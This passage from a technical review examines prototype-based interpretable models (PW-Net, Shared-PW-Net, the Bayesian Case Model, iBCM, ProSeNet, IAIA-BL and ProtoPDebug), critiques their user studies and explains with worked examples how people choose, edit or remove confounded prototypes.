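Suppose steering has two prototypes, a left turn with a weight of −1 and a right turn with a weight of 1, and the current scene is at squared distances of 0.1 and 2 from them. The similarities are 2.40 and 0.41, so the steering output is 0.41 − 2.40 = −1.99, which means a left turn. If the acceleration prototype has a weight of 1 and is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the scene, the acceleration output is 1.10. The explanation is that the car steers left and speeds up because the scene resembles an example of each.

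Training changes only the projection networks. It adjusts them until PW-Net's actions match those of the original agent, a procedure called distillation.

A person chooses the picture of a left turn, but the projection network determines what counts as similar to it. To imitate the agent, the network only has to place the states in which the agent steers left close to the left-turn prototype. It could do this by responding to the bend in the road, or to anything else in z that accompanies left turns. The explanation would look equally sensible either way. Hand-picking can therefore ensure that people recognise the prototype, but not that the network matches scenes to it for the reason people assume.

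PW-Net also doesn't copy the original agent perfectly. In the game Pong, it chose the same action 88.9% of the time, according to Borzillo and colleagues. This isn't a problem if PW-Net itself plays the game, because the prototypes then produce the actions they explain. But if the original agent played and PW-Net only supplied explanations, about one explanation in nine would be for an action the agent didn't take.

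### What PW-Net's user study compared

Kenny and colleagues report in their abstract that users had better trust calibration and task performance with PW-Nets than with black-box agents or standard interpretability approaches. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an agent where it performs well and doubt it where it is likely to fail. This result is more useful than a high clarity rating, and it concerns telling good outputs from bad ones, the skill people lacked most with machine-chosen prototypes.

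But the abstract mentions no comparison with a PW-Net whose prototypes were chosen by an algorithm. An advantage over a black box shows that prototypes are better than no explanation, and an advantage over other explanation methods suggests that they are a better format. Neither shows that hand-picking the prototypes matters, because four scenes selected by an algorithm might have helped just as much.

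PW-Net also combines several human decisions. People choose a scene, link it to a named concept such as "brake", and set its weight. Someone who sees a scene labelled "brake" might learn as much from the label as from the scene itself. A machine-chosen scene with the same label would have that benefit too.

PW-Net's first author later introduced CW-Net (Kenny, 2024), a related wrapper for the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, and used it on a real car. Its explanations helped the person behind the wheel predict the car's behaviour, but they use human-interpretable concepts instead of stored examples, so this result is not evidence that hand-picked prototypes are easier to understand.

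### What happens when training finds the prototypes

In 2023, Borzillo and colleagues tried to remove the human choice with Shared-PW-Net, which learns both its prototypes and its final weights. As in ProtoPool, each action has slots, here two or three, and training gradually determines which prototype from a shared pool fills each one. A penalty discourages an action's slots from all holding the same prototype.

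Borzillo and colleagues chose the initial prototypes by collecting the states in which the original agent performed each action, grouping them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and taking the centre of each group. After the first ten rounds of training, they used projection every two rounds to replace each prototype with the nearest real state.

They compared Shared-PW-Net with the original PW-Net and two variants that also learn their prototypes, called PW-Net* and PW-Net**. The results are averages over 15 random seeds, with 30 games per seed. The imitation error in the table is the mean squared difference between the model's actions and the original agent's.

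| Model | Prototypes | Car Racing reward | Car Racing imitation error | Pong reward | Pong agreement with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PW-Net | hand-picked | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | learned | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.1% |
| PW-Net* | learned | 112.05 | 343.80 | 8.85 | 84.8% |
| PW-Net** | learned | 111.97 | 2.88 | 9.97 | 81.7% |
| Original agent | none | 218.41 | – | 11.94 | – |

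Shared-PW-Net matched PW-Net's reward in Car Racing and exceeded it in Pong. Its scores are the best of eight configurations for each game, which would normally exaggerate its advantage, but in Pong even the worst of the eight scored 11.84, more than PW-Net's 10.72. PW-Net, however, imitated the original agent more closely, particularly in Car Racing.

With learned prototypes instead of hand-picked ones, PW-Net* performed poorly, losing more than 100 points of reward in Car Racing. But it also uses one projection network for all prototypes, learns the final weights, and carries out projection only once, at the end of training. Any of these changes could have caused the loss, so the results don't show that a model needs a person to choose its prototypes.

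Shared-PW-Net's performance suggests that the missing human choice was not the cause. The model also has a single projection network, learned weights and learned prototypes, yet it performs as well as the original agent. Borzillo and colleagues attribute this to both the slots and the clustered starting points. The slots probably matter more, because one version with random starting points still scored 219.05 in Car Racing, and the worst of these versions scored 211.48.

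The two failed variants differ only in whether the prototypes are projected once, at the end of training, or repeatedly during it. Repeated projection cut the imitation error from 343.80 to 2.88, probably because a single projection at the end moves the prototypes after the rest of the model has stopped adapting. The reward stayed at about 112, however, so better imitation on average didn't make the car drive any better.

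None of these figures measures understanding. Borzillo and colleagues interpreted the learned prototypes themselves and ran no user study. In one Car Racing model with six prototypes, they identified two as right turns and one as a left turn. The model also used the left-turn prototype for acceleration, which they associated with roads without pronounced curves. A viewer would have to accept the same picture as an example of both turning left and driving fairly straight. ProtoPool's shared prototypes caused a similar problem in Davoodi and colleagues' study. If people found Shared-PW-Net harder to understand than PW-Net, the reason could be that it shares prototypes, rather than that no human chose them.

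### Selecting prototypes with an algorithm

A fairer comparison would keep PW-Net as it is and change only the prototypes. Vamshi and Yang came close to this in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They separated finding the prototypes from training the wrapper. An algorithm selects one real state for each action, and PW-Net then uses these states instead of hand-picked ones.

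The algorithm starts with a record of the trained agent playing the game. Each entry contains the encoder's vector for a state and the action the agent took. Each state must belong to one action class, so when an agent can take several actions at once, Vamshi and Yang label the state with the strongest one. For Car Racing, the classes are accelerate, brake, left and right.

A small network then converts each state vector, which typically has about 100 numbers, into one with 50. Two losses determine how it arranges the states. One separates the classes by giving every action a movable reference vector, pulling states with that action towards it and pushing other states away.

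The other loss preserves the way that similar states are arranged within the agent's latent space. The algorithm takes a state, collects its near neighbours, and fits a flat three-dimensional patch through them. It adds a neighbour only if the patch still describes all its members well. States on the same patch should stay close together after the conversion, and states that lie off it should move further away. The similarity between a state and a patch is

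similarity = 1 / (1 + o²)^a × 1 / (1 + p)^b

where o is the state's distance from the patch and p is its distance along the patch from the state at the centre. Vamshi and Yang make a larger than b. With a = 4 and b = 0.5, values they use in some of their tests, a state one unit along the patch has a similarity of 0.71, and a state one unit off it has a similarity of 0.06. So the algorithm treats two fairly distant states as related if a chain of small, regular changes connects them.

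When training ends, the real state closest to each action's reference vector becomes that action's prototype. The prototype is meant to represent its class and differ clearly from the others. Neither loss measures whether a person would find it clear.

Vamshi and Yang tested the method in six environments. Four represent the state with physical quantities such as position and speed, while Car Racing and Pong use images.

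| Environment | How PW-Net's prototypes were set | PW-Net reward | Automatic selection | Original agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | by people | 220.72 | 220.91 | 219.56 |
| Pong | by people | 10.72 | 14.96 | 12.07 |
| BipedalWalker | by rule | 308.27 | 312.10 | 312.32 |
| Lunar Lander | by rule | 216.38 | 218.01 | 214.75 |
| Acrobot | by rule | −84.67 | −83.12 | −85.54 |
| Humanoid Standup | by rule | 74,980 | 75,113 | 74,931 |

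Automatic selection scored at least as well as PW-Net in all six rows, but only two of them involve hand-picked prototypes. In the other four, Vamshi and Yang set PW-Net's prototypes by rule, without anyone looking through the states to pick good ones. They describe the rule in two ways. In one description, they took an idealised action, with one control fully on and the rest at zero, and used the closest real example. In the other, they used the average of each class in Humanoid Standup and Acrobot.

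The two rows with hand-picked prototypes have a different weakness. Vamshi and Yang reused PW-Net's published scores for Car Racing and Pong instead of rerunning it, because they could not faithfully reproduce the prototypes, which they say came from a survey of people. They also say that all methods shared the same training procedure and random seeds, but that can't be guaranteed for scores from an earlier paper.

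This matters for the small differences. Automatic selection beat PW-Net by 0.19 points in Car Racing, but Borzillo and colleagues' PW-Net score for that game differs from Vamshi and Yang's by 2.15 points. The advantage in Pong is much larger, at 4.24 points. But both papers give PW-Net's Pong score as 10.72 ± 0.26, which suggests that they are quoting the same measurement. The two methods that choose prototypes automatically have therefore probably beaten one earlier result, not two independent ones.

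The rewards show that an agent can play well without hand-picked prototypes, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the prototypes work as explanations. Even the rule-based prototypes gave rewards close to those of the original agents, probably because the trainable projection networks can adapt to many different examples. A prototype that most people would find baffling might give equally high rewards.

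### What the 50 participants saw

Vamshi and Yang's user study used Car Racing because people understand driving without special training. One group of 25 saw the machine-chosen prototypes as an explanation of how the car behaves. Another group of 25 read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

Both groups saw the same 20 scenes and predicted, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each. The car drove safely in all ten scenes from the standard game and failed in all ten from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles.

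The groups gave similar ratings to the ten standard scenes. In the modified scenes, the group without an explanation tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the group with prototypes gave ratings closer to what happened. The similar ratings for the standard scenes make it less likely that the prototypes simply made people more cautious about everything. But Vamshi and Yang report no significance test, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference might be due to chance.

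The choice of scenes makes the result harder to interpret. Every unfamiliar scene was a failure and every familiar one was safe, so a participant could do well by rating a scene unsafe whenever it didn't look like the prototypes. That is a sensible use of prototypes, since an agent is more likely to fail in conditions unlike those it trained on, but it requires no knowledge of how the car chooses between steering and braking. No group saw a few random pictures of the standard track, which might have worked just as well.

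This part of the study, a form of forward simulation, compared showing participants machine-chosen prototypes with showing them no explanation. Hand-picked prototypes appeared only in a separate task, where participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each prototype represented its action. Participants rated the two kinds about equally for acceleration and slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions.

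Vamshi and Yang call these differences marginal and conclude that their method is comparably interpretable in practice. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. They again report no significance test, and failing to find a clear difference does not show that two methods are equivalent. To show that, they would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then rule out a difference of that size.

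The opposite conclusion, that people choose better prototypes, is also uncertain. Car Racing has four action classes and the method selects one prototype for each, so the comparison covers only four pairs of pictures. The human choice scored higher in three pairs and about the same in the fourth. If neither method were better in general, one method would still score higher in all three of those pairs a quarter of the time. More participants would make the ratings of these pictures more precise, but would not show whether another person's choices, or another run of the algorithm, would have done as well.

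The question put to the raters also favours hand-picked prototypes. A person choosing an example of braking will probably look for a typical one, and the raters judged how well the example represented braking. The question therefore tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Davoodi and colleagues' objection to fine-grained ratings also applies here, particularly because the differences are so small.

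Vamshi and Yang argue that their method is most useful in environments where people can't pick prototypes at all. In Humanoid Standup, for example, a long list of numbers describes the body, which has 17 controls, so nobody could easily choose a good example. But a person who can't read the lists well enough to choose one will probably not learn much from one that an algorithm has chosen. Researchers could turn the numbers into pictures of the body, but that would also make it easier for people to choose prototypes themselves. The user study covered only Car Racing, so the claim that the method makes agents understandable in these harder environments has no direct support.

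### How to isolate the effect of human choice

A clean experiment would build several PW-Nets around one trained agent, all with the same encoder, number of prototypes, final weights and training. The people and the algorithm would choose prototypes from the same collection of real states. Participants would see every prototype at the same size, with the same label and in the same position, and would not know whether a person or the algorithm had chosen it.

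The number of prototypes needs particular care because it affects the agent as well as the viewer. When Vamshi and Yang varied it, the reward in BipedalWalker rose and then levelled off, but in Pong it rose and then fell. Comparing one hand-picked prototype per action with five machine-chosen ones would not show whether a difference came from who chose the prototypes or from how many there were.

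Many people should choose prototypes independently, and the algorithm should run many times with different random seeds. With 20 sets of each kind, divided among the participants, researchers could tell whether human choices are better in general or whether one person happened to choose an especially clear example of a left turn. It would also help to record who chose the prototypes, because an engineer who knows the agent may choose differently from a member of the public. Accounts of PW-Net differ on this point. Borzillo and colleagues say its creators defined the prototypes, whereas Vamshi and Yang say they came from a survey.

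Another group of participants should see randomly selected states with the correct action labels, as a baseline like the random prototypes in the Proto-lm study. Neither Borzillo and colleagues nor Vamshi and Yang tested people with such a baseline.

Participants' main task should be to study the prototypes and then predict what the agent will do in new scenes, without seeing the similarity scores for those scenes. The test should include unfamiliar scenes that the car handles safely and familiar ones where it fails, so that participants can't succeed just by noticing a red obstacle. Participants could rate clarity afterwards, to check whether the prototypes they like also help them predict.

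Even with identical displays, the comparison would be difficult to interpret because changing the prototypes changes the model. A PW-Net with hand-picked prototypes might behave more predictably than one with machine-chosen prototypes, so participants could do better with it even if they ignored the pictures. Researchers could measure this difference by asking separate groups to predict each PW-Net's behavior without seeing the prototypes. If accuracy rose from 60% without prototypes to 70% with them for the hand-picked version, and from 50% to 65% for the machine-chosen version, the hand-picked version would be easier to predict overall, but its prototypes would have helped less.

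Such an experiment would need many more participants than Vamshi and Yang had. With 25 people in each group and the usual statistical standards (a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a study can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.5 takes about 64 people per group, and 0.2 takes nearly 400. If the advantage of hand-picked prototypes is as small as it appears from the ratings, a study the size of Vamshi and Yang's would probably miss it.

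## What happens when users add, rewrite or delete prototypes?

Choosing every prototype from scratch takes a lot of work and requires knowing the data well enough to find good examples. Some systems instead let people edit prototypes that a model has already proposed. Most of the evidence on this approach dates from 2014 to 2019. People liked the results of their own edits, but the clearest sign that prototypes improved understanding comes from an experiment in which participants didn't edit them.

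### The Bayesian Case Model

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014) introduced a statistical model that sorts unlabelled data into clusters. Like ProtoPNet, it uses prototypes to explain its output, though it isn't a neural network. Each cluster has one prototype, which is a real item from the dataset, and a set of important features that other members should share with it. In a collection of recipes, the model found a chili cluster whose prototype was called "Generic Chili Recipe". The important features were beer, chili powder and tomato, so other recipes could belong to the cluster without sharing the rest of the ingredients. Because the model lists these features, users don't have to guess which ones matter, as they do with ProtoPNet's rectangles.

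The model assumes that the members of a cluster tend to copy the prototype's important features. For each feature, it gives every possible value a weight:

weight = λ × (1 + c) if the feature is important and the prototype has that value, and λ otherwise

In a toy dataset of smiley faces, Kim, Rudin and Shah set λ to 1 and c to 50. If colour is important and has three possible values, the prototype's colour has a weight of 51 and the other two have weights of 1 each. Before any data are seen, the expected share of the cluster with the prototype's colour is therefore about 96% (51/53). If colour is unimportant, the expected share of each colour is one third.

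An algorithm called Gibbs sampling fits the model. It starts with random guesses about the clusters, prototypes and important features. It then redraws each guess in turn, favouring values that fit the data and the other guesses, and repeats this many times.

The human experiment used recipes because people can judge them without special training. Each of 24 participants saw the ingredients, but not the names, of 16 recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half of the recipes, participants saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. For the other half, they saw the top ingredients that latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard clustering method, had found for each cluster.

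Participants gave 165 correct answers out of 192 (85.9%) with the prototypes and 137 out of 192 (71.3%) with LDA, a statistically significant difference. Participants spent about the same time on both methods.

Kim, Rudin and Shah strengthened the comparison by showing a plain list of ingredients for both methods and matching the lengths of the lists, so the prototypes' advantage did not come from length or presentation. The prototypes probably helped more because the ingredients of a real recipe go together, which makes the dish easier to recognise. The correct answers were also the clusters that the models had assigned, so the task comes close to forward simulation.

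However, participants saw the prototypes without the important features, so the experiment did not test the most distinctive part of the explanation. Participants also reported no significant preference for either method, even though they did much better with one. As in Hase and Bansal's study, people's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how much it helped them.

### Letting users change the clusters

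A dataset can often be divided in several equally good ways. Customer records, for example, might cluster neatly by region or by what people buy, and only the user knows which is more useful. Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015) therefore made the Bayesian Case Model interactive in *iBCM*. Users can promote any item to be the prototype of a cluster and mark features of a prototype as important or unimportant.

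For each edit in iBCM, users say whether they are "somewhat confident" or "very confident". A "very confident" edit fixes the feature's status so that the model can't change it. A "somewhat confident" edit changes only the prior probability that the feature is important, which is 80% by default. When a user marks a feature as important, iBCM multiplies this probability by a constant greater than 1, up to a limit of 100%. A constant of 1.1, for example, would raise it to 88%, and the data could still lead the model to treat the feature as unimportant.

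iBCM then has to find clusters that fit the edit. If a user marks yellow as important for a cluster, iBCM first assigns the colour of every yellow item to that cluster and shuffles the other assignments at random. From there it resumes Gibbs sampling, so the search begins near what the user asked for but can move towards patterns in the data. If the result conflicts with a "somewhat confident" edit, the interface points out the conflict and invites the user to repeat the edit with more confidence.

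Kim, Glassman and colleagues tested iBCM with 24 people and eight sets of simple shapes, each of which could be clustered in several equally good ways. Participants first said how they wanted to group the shapes, for example by colour. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the original model's grouping matched their preference, edited the clusters until they were satisfied, and rated the match again. The ratings rose significantly for all eight sets.

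Kim, Glassman and colleagues report z-scores of about 6.1, but with one pair of ratings from each of 24 people, the test they name can't produce a z-score above about 4.9 (the square root of 24). They must have calculated the scores in some other way. This casts little doubt on the improvement itself. The study's design made an improvement very likely, because the original model had no information about what participants wanted, and participants could keep editing until they got it.

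The experiment therefore shows that people without training in machine learning can control the model through prototypes and features. This control is useful, but it doesn't mean they understand the model. A person can click until the yellow shapes are together and still be unable to predict where the model would put a new shape.

### Teachers and student programs

The more realistic test involved teachers of introductory programming, who may have hundreds of student solutions to read. A program called OverCode first gave the same name to variables that did the same job in different solutions. iBCM then clustered the solutions by the keywords and variables they contained. In a pilot with three teachers, Kim, Glassman and colleagues found that even one solution that didn't fit its cluster caused confusion. The teachers also wanted to work with the structure of the code rather than with keywords.

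Kim (2015), in *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, reports a fuller study with 12 teachers and 554 solutions from 48 assignments. The teachers had ten minutes per assignment to list all the approaches students had taken. They used iBCM for some assignments and the original model for others. With the original model, they couldn't edit anything but could press a button to see a different grouping. The button makes this a good control, because it gave teachers something to do and more than one way of looking at the solutions.

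The teachers preferred iBCM and said it helped them more in exploring the full range of solutions (p < 0.001). They also said changing the prototypes and important features was helpful. But three of the survey results Kim lists were not significant: whether iBCM made the teachers more productive, whether they relied on it more, and whether they saw more types of solution with it. The last result, which is the closest to the task, had a p-value of 0.35.

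Researchers could have settled the matter by counting how many real approaches each of the teachers' lists contained, but Kim reports the survey answers instead. Some of the teachers' comments suggest that editing has a drawback. One said the version without editing "really forced me to look through all the different solution groups" and read the code. Another had fewer insights with that version but was more sure of them. Buçinca and colleagues' finding about attention may apply here, since people may skim the rest when a tool helps them find what they are looking for.

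Ratings from people who have just edited a model have another weakness, because giving feedback can itself change what people think of the model. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes image recognition experiments in which people who gave more interactive feedback were biased against the system. It also cites research in which such users trusted the system more. Since the effect can go in either direction, researchers can't simply subtract it from a satisfaction score.

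The original recipe experiment measured understanding without any editing, and the studies of iBCM measured satisfaction with editing. A study could fairly easily combine the two by having some people edit the recipe clusters and others then assign new recipes to either the edited clusters or the original ones.

### Editing prototype sentences

ProSeNet, introduced in 2019, brought this kind of editing to neural networks that process sequences, such as sentences or logs of vehicle faults. It works much like ProtoPNet, except that its prototypes are sequences rather than image patches. For example, it might label a restaurant review negative because it resembles a stored complaint about rude staff.

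Users can add a prototype by supplying a sentence, which the network's encoder converts into a vector. They can also rewrite a prototype's sentence, which changes the vector, or delete the prototype. Deleting a redundant prototype usually changes little because a similar one remains, but deleting the only prototype for some kind of complaint leaves reviews with that complaint without a close match. For image networks, *But that's not why* (Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people delete prototypes that rest on a confound, and some methods split a prototype that mixes several things.

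After an edit, the network needs fine-tuning, or further training from its current state. The user's sentences have to stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. Projection would replace each new sentence with the nearest training example, undoing the user's work. If the encoder changes too, the system has to recompute the prototypes' vectors from their sentences so that the sentences on the screen still match the vectors the network uses.

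Accuracy can stay the same after users edit prototypes even if the texts match those prototypes less closely, because fine-tuning can compensate by changing the weights. Suppose a review has a similarity of 0.8 to a negative prototype and 0.5 to a positive one, and both prototypes have a weight of 2. The scores are 1.6 and 1.0, which gives the negative class a probability of about 65%. If a user rewrites the negative prototype and its similarity to the review falls to 0.6, the negative score drops to 1.2 and the probability to about 55%. Fine-tuning could restore the original 65% just by raising the negative prototype's weight from 2 to about 2.67, but the review would still be less similar to the rewritten prototype than it was to the original.

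### What the refinement experiment can show

ProSeNet's developers also had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers evaluate prototypes for a model that classifies the sentiment of text. Participants read an input sentence and picked which of three prototype sentences was closest to it in sentiment. The developers concluded that human refinement made the prototypes more interpretable without hurting the model's performance.

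The task is sensible because it tests whether a prototype resembles its match, which is where people had the most trouble with image networks. It also improves on the iBCM studies by having participants choose an answer instead of rating their own satisfaction. However, anyone who has edited the prototypes will find them familiar, so other people need to evaluate them to show that they are clearer in general.

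Even then, it would be hard to say what caused an improvement, because people who edit sentences tend to make them shorter and blunter. In *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021), for example, a model judged a lukewarm comment about a company's staff to be negative. Its machine-chosen prototype was a two-sentence complaint that employees treat customers as a bother and have no service skills. After human interaction, the prototype became "They offer a bad service."

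The new sentence is easier to read and clearly negative. In a test of which prototype best matches an input's sentiment, it would probably do well for almost any negative input. But it says less about why the model classified this comment as negative. The original prototype at least suggests that the model linked the comment to unhelpful employees, while the replacement would fit a complaint about slow delivery equally well. A rewrite can therefore make a prototype's sentiment clearer but the explanation less specific.

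This kind of improvement may not require human judgment. ProSeNet's training is already designed to produce simple prototypes, and an algorithm could shorten them further. To isolate the effect of human editing, researchers would have to compare human-edited sentences with automatically shortened ones of the same length, and fine-tune the network in the same way for both. They would also need a task in which blunt sentences have no advantage, such as choosing between several negative prototypes that complain about different things.

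Later work has extended the editing tools more than it has tested them. *ProtoSteer* (2019), a follow-up to ProSeNet, lets domain experts inspect and revise prototypes without going through the model's developers. Its evidence comes from case studies and expert interviews on text sentiment and vehicle faults. The most visible change it reports is again more concise prototypes, with similar accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues made it possible to add, remove and replace prototypes in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Like iBCM, their system takes account of how certain users are. They did not set out to measure interpretability, and they point out that people disagree about what makes a good explanation. If so, a prototype that one user has rewritten to their own taste may be no clearer to another.

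## Can people find and remove prototypes that rest on the wrong feature?

Confounds are one of the clearest cases for letting people edit a model, because there is usually a right answer to whether an image prototype shows a bird or the branch under it. By contrast, people may disagree about how to phrase a prototype sentence. In the studies so far, people easily recognised visible confounds when judging a few patches at a time, but were much less reliable when searching through 1,509 prototypes. Removing a confound from the network is a separate problem, because further training can bring it back.

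### Why deletion can fail

In the toy network, deleting the bark prototype left the woodpecker and the sparrow with equal scores of 1.10. If training then continues on the same pictures, matching a prototype to bark still lowers the loss, because all the woodpeckers sit on bark. The remaining prototype, Woodpecker B, can move to the deleted prototype's position, and the network would then rely on bark again. Woodpecker B's similarity to the picture would rise from 1.10 to 2.40, and the woodpecker's probability from 50% to about 79%.

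Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) warn of this relapse in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*. Retraining only the final weights would stop any prototype from moving to the bark, but they explain that this may also fail. When a confound is strong, the network relies mainly on it, and the other prototypes of the class may never learn anything useful, so the deletion leaves little to classify with. In one of their networks, both prototypes for a species had learned the same coloured square, which the researchers had added to the training pictures. This is an extreme case of the redundancy that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found.

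Deleting prototypes may be enough on its own when the confound is weaker. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023), which covers fractures and skin cancer, reports that people could correct the network's reasoning by disabling undesired prototypes. A model may return to the wrong feature when training resumes, including during the fine-tuning that text models such as ProSeNet need after a deletion.

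### Marking the relevant region

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a ProtoPNet on mammograms. It had high validation accuracy but relied on confounds, parts of the image with no medical relevance. Their own model, IAIA-BL, classifies the edge of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharp), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating from it), then uses the scores for the three types to estimate whether the mass is malignant.

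On 30 of the images, a radiologist marked the parts of the edge that were relevant to its type. The other images had only a rectangle around the mass. IAIA-BL adds a loss that penalises activation outside the marked area:

fine-annotation loss = Σ over images [ Σ over same-type prototypes ‖m ⊙ A‖ + Σ over other prototypes ‖A‖ ]

A is the map of a prototype's similarity to each part of the image. The mask m is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 at relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a prototype for spiculated edges scores 3 and 4 at two points in healthy tissue and 6 on a marked spike. The mask removes the 6, so the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A prototype for blurred edges shouldn't respond to a spiculated mass at all, so with the same scores the mask would keep all three, and the penalty would be √(3² + 4² + 6²),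 or about 7.8.

IAIA-BL correctly identified the type of edge in 83% of 78 test images (95% confidence interval 75% to 92%). Barnett and colleagues observed no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary neural network trained on the same data, but a difference of a few percentage points could easily go undetected in a test set this small.

They also introduced activation precision, the share of a prototype's most active pixels (the top 5%) that lie in the region the radiologist marked. By this measure, IAIA-BL's explanations were more likely than GradCAM's heatmaps to fall on the mass and less likely to fall on healthy tissue. The loss rewards this behaviour, so the result shows that the training carried over to new images, not that doctors found the explanations easier to use.

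Some of the improvement over ProtoPNet may come from how IAIA-BL scores prototypes, rather than from the radiologist's marks. IAIA-BL averages a prototype's nine highest similarities across 196 positions, whereas ProtoPNet takes only the highest. Barnett and colleagues say this change alone increased performance dramatically.

A mask can also specify only where the network should look, not what it should look for. A prototype that stays on the edge of the mass could still respond to brightness or to image compression, like the networks in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Each mask applies to a single image, so a person has to mark the background again in the next one.

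### Repelling prototypes from rejected features

Gerstenberger and colleagues ask users to judge prototypes instead of pixels. When a user rejects a prototype, the system stores its vector as an "antitype", which pushes prototypes away during further training. The added loss is ProtoPNet's similarity formula applied to a prototype and an antitype, divided by its maximum value:

refinement loss = max [ log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) ] / (−log ε)

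Because of the maximum, the loss depends only on the prototype closest to an antitype. If the two coincide, the loss is 1. With ε = 0.0001, it falls to about 0.26 at a squared distance of 0.1 and to 0.04 at a squared distance of 2. Another term is meant to keep the prototypes within the part of latent space that real image patches can occupy, since training could otherwise move them away from the antitypes into regions that don't correspond to any real patch.

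A repelled prototype may move to a different piece of background, so the procedure runs in rounds. In each round, the system projects the prototypes onto real patches, the user rejects the bad prototypes, and the network trains again.

Gerstenberger and colleagues tested this with 2,000 prototypes on the 200 bird species. Before any correction, between 157 and 251 prototypes showed no part of a bird, depending on the run. After one round of correction, 38 to 77 showed no part of a bird, and none of these covered the same patch as before. After five rounds, the number fell to about zero. Accuracy dropped from 77.8% to 74.9%.

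Switching off the background prototypes and retraining the final weights gave 77.6% accuracy, a change easily explained by chance. The simpler method was therefore more accurate here. This is consistent with Bontempelli and colleagues' warning, because the background was probably a weak confound in these pictures. On average, about 1,800 prototypes overlapped a bird, so the network still had many it could use to classify the pictures.

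The antitypes improved the prototypes, whereas switching prototypes off removes the worst ones and leaves the mediocre ones unchanged. Of the 2,000 prototypes, the number that overlapped the bird by at least 75% rose from 1,077 in the original network to 1,583 after five rounds.

Gerstenberger and colleagues intended the method for people with no knowledge of machine learning, but they didn't test it with any such people. Instead, a program stood in for the user. It compared each patch with the bird outlines that came with the dataset and accepted any patch that overlapped the bird at all. About 700 of the original prototypes overlapped the bird by less than 75%. The program applied the same rule to all of them, but a person would probably hesitate over many, and two people might disagree.

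### Forgetting and remembering

ProtoPDebug, developed by Bontempelli and colleagues, works in a similar way but gives users more control over what to forbid. It shows the training images that activate each prototype most strongly and highlights the active areas. The user can mark an activation as confounded or as particularly good. ProtoPDebug then cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation, converts it into a vector with the backbone, and adds the vector to a list of forbidden features or a list of features to keep.

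Users can forbid a feature for one class or for all of them. For example, they might let the model use snow to recognize winter scenes but not wolves. The ban applies to every image that contains the feature, so users don't have to mark it in each one, as they would with a mask.

Once the user has judged every prototype, the network trains further with two extra losses:

forgetting loss = (1/v) × Σ over classes of max s(p, f)

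remembering loss = −(1/v) × Σ over classes of min s(p, k)

Here v is the number of classes and s is ProtoPNet's similarity. For each class, p stands for any of its prototypes, f for any of its forbidden features and k for any feature to keep. The total loss is

ProtoPNet's loss + λ₁ × forgetting loss + λ₂ × remembering loss

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each addition. Then the next round begins, and the process ends when the user finds no more confounds.

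Suppose the woodpecker's two prototypes are at squared distances of 0.1 and 2 from a forbidden bark vector. Their similarities to it are 2.40 and 0.41. ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss counts only the larger, so the woodpecker adds 2.40 to the sum. Training pushes the closer prototype away. If the other one meanwhile drifts towards the bark vector and its similarity becomes the larger, training pushes it away too, which discourages the model from relying on bark again.

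The remembering loss finds the weakest match between any prototype of a class and any approved feature, and strengthens it. Taken literally, this pulls every prototype of the class towards every approved feature. If a user approves a head and a wing, the head prototype has to resemble the wing as well, which could make the prototypes less distinct. There is little evidence on whether this happens, because Bontempelli and colleagues hardly used the loss. They switched it off for the bird experiments and used it only in the last round of an X-ray experiment, with a weight of 0.01, whereas the forgetting loss had a weight of 200 at the start of that experiment.

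They also turned off projection in all their experiments because it tended to move prototypes closer to the confounds. Without projection, the patches users see are only the closest matches to a prototype, so users are judging an approximation of what the network stores.

### How well ProtoPDebug works

Bontempelli and colleagues first compared ProtoPDebug with IAIA-BL's loss on five bird species. They added a coloured square to every training picture of three species, using a different colour for each, and left the test pictures unmarked. Given one example of each square to forget, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained on unmarked pictures. IAIA-BL's loss gave no improvement with three masks, and still fell short when every training picture had one. But it might have done better with other settings. Bontempelli and colleagues used the loss weight from the mammogram study and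 found that other values gave inconsistent results.

ProtoPDebug sometimes learned to recognise water instead of the squares. Nobody had forbidden the use of water, and the experiment had no second round in which someone could.

Bontempelli and colleagues next tested ProtoPDebug with natural backgrounds and real people. They looked for bird species that ProtoPNet recognised partly by their surroundings and debugged the model on five of the worst affected. In each round, ten new participants from the crowdsourcing site Prolific said whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background. ProtoPDebug treated a patch as a confound if at least eight of the ten said it was background.

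Participants agreed with one another 96% of the time. The original network had learned prototypes of branches for two of the species and of sky for another. After the first round of corrections, most of these confounds did not return, but new ones appeared, such as the sea. After the second round, participants accepted all the prototypes.

Bontempelli and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the network recognizes most pictures of a species and rarely assigns other pictures to it. The average score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Two species improved by 0.26 each, and another by 0.01. Average activation precision rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The test set has only about 28 pictures per species, so the figures for individual species are rough. The gains would probably be smaller for species that the network didn't identify by their backgrounds.

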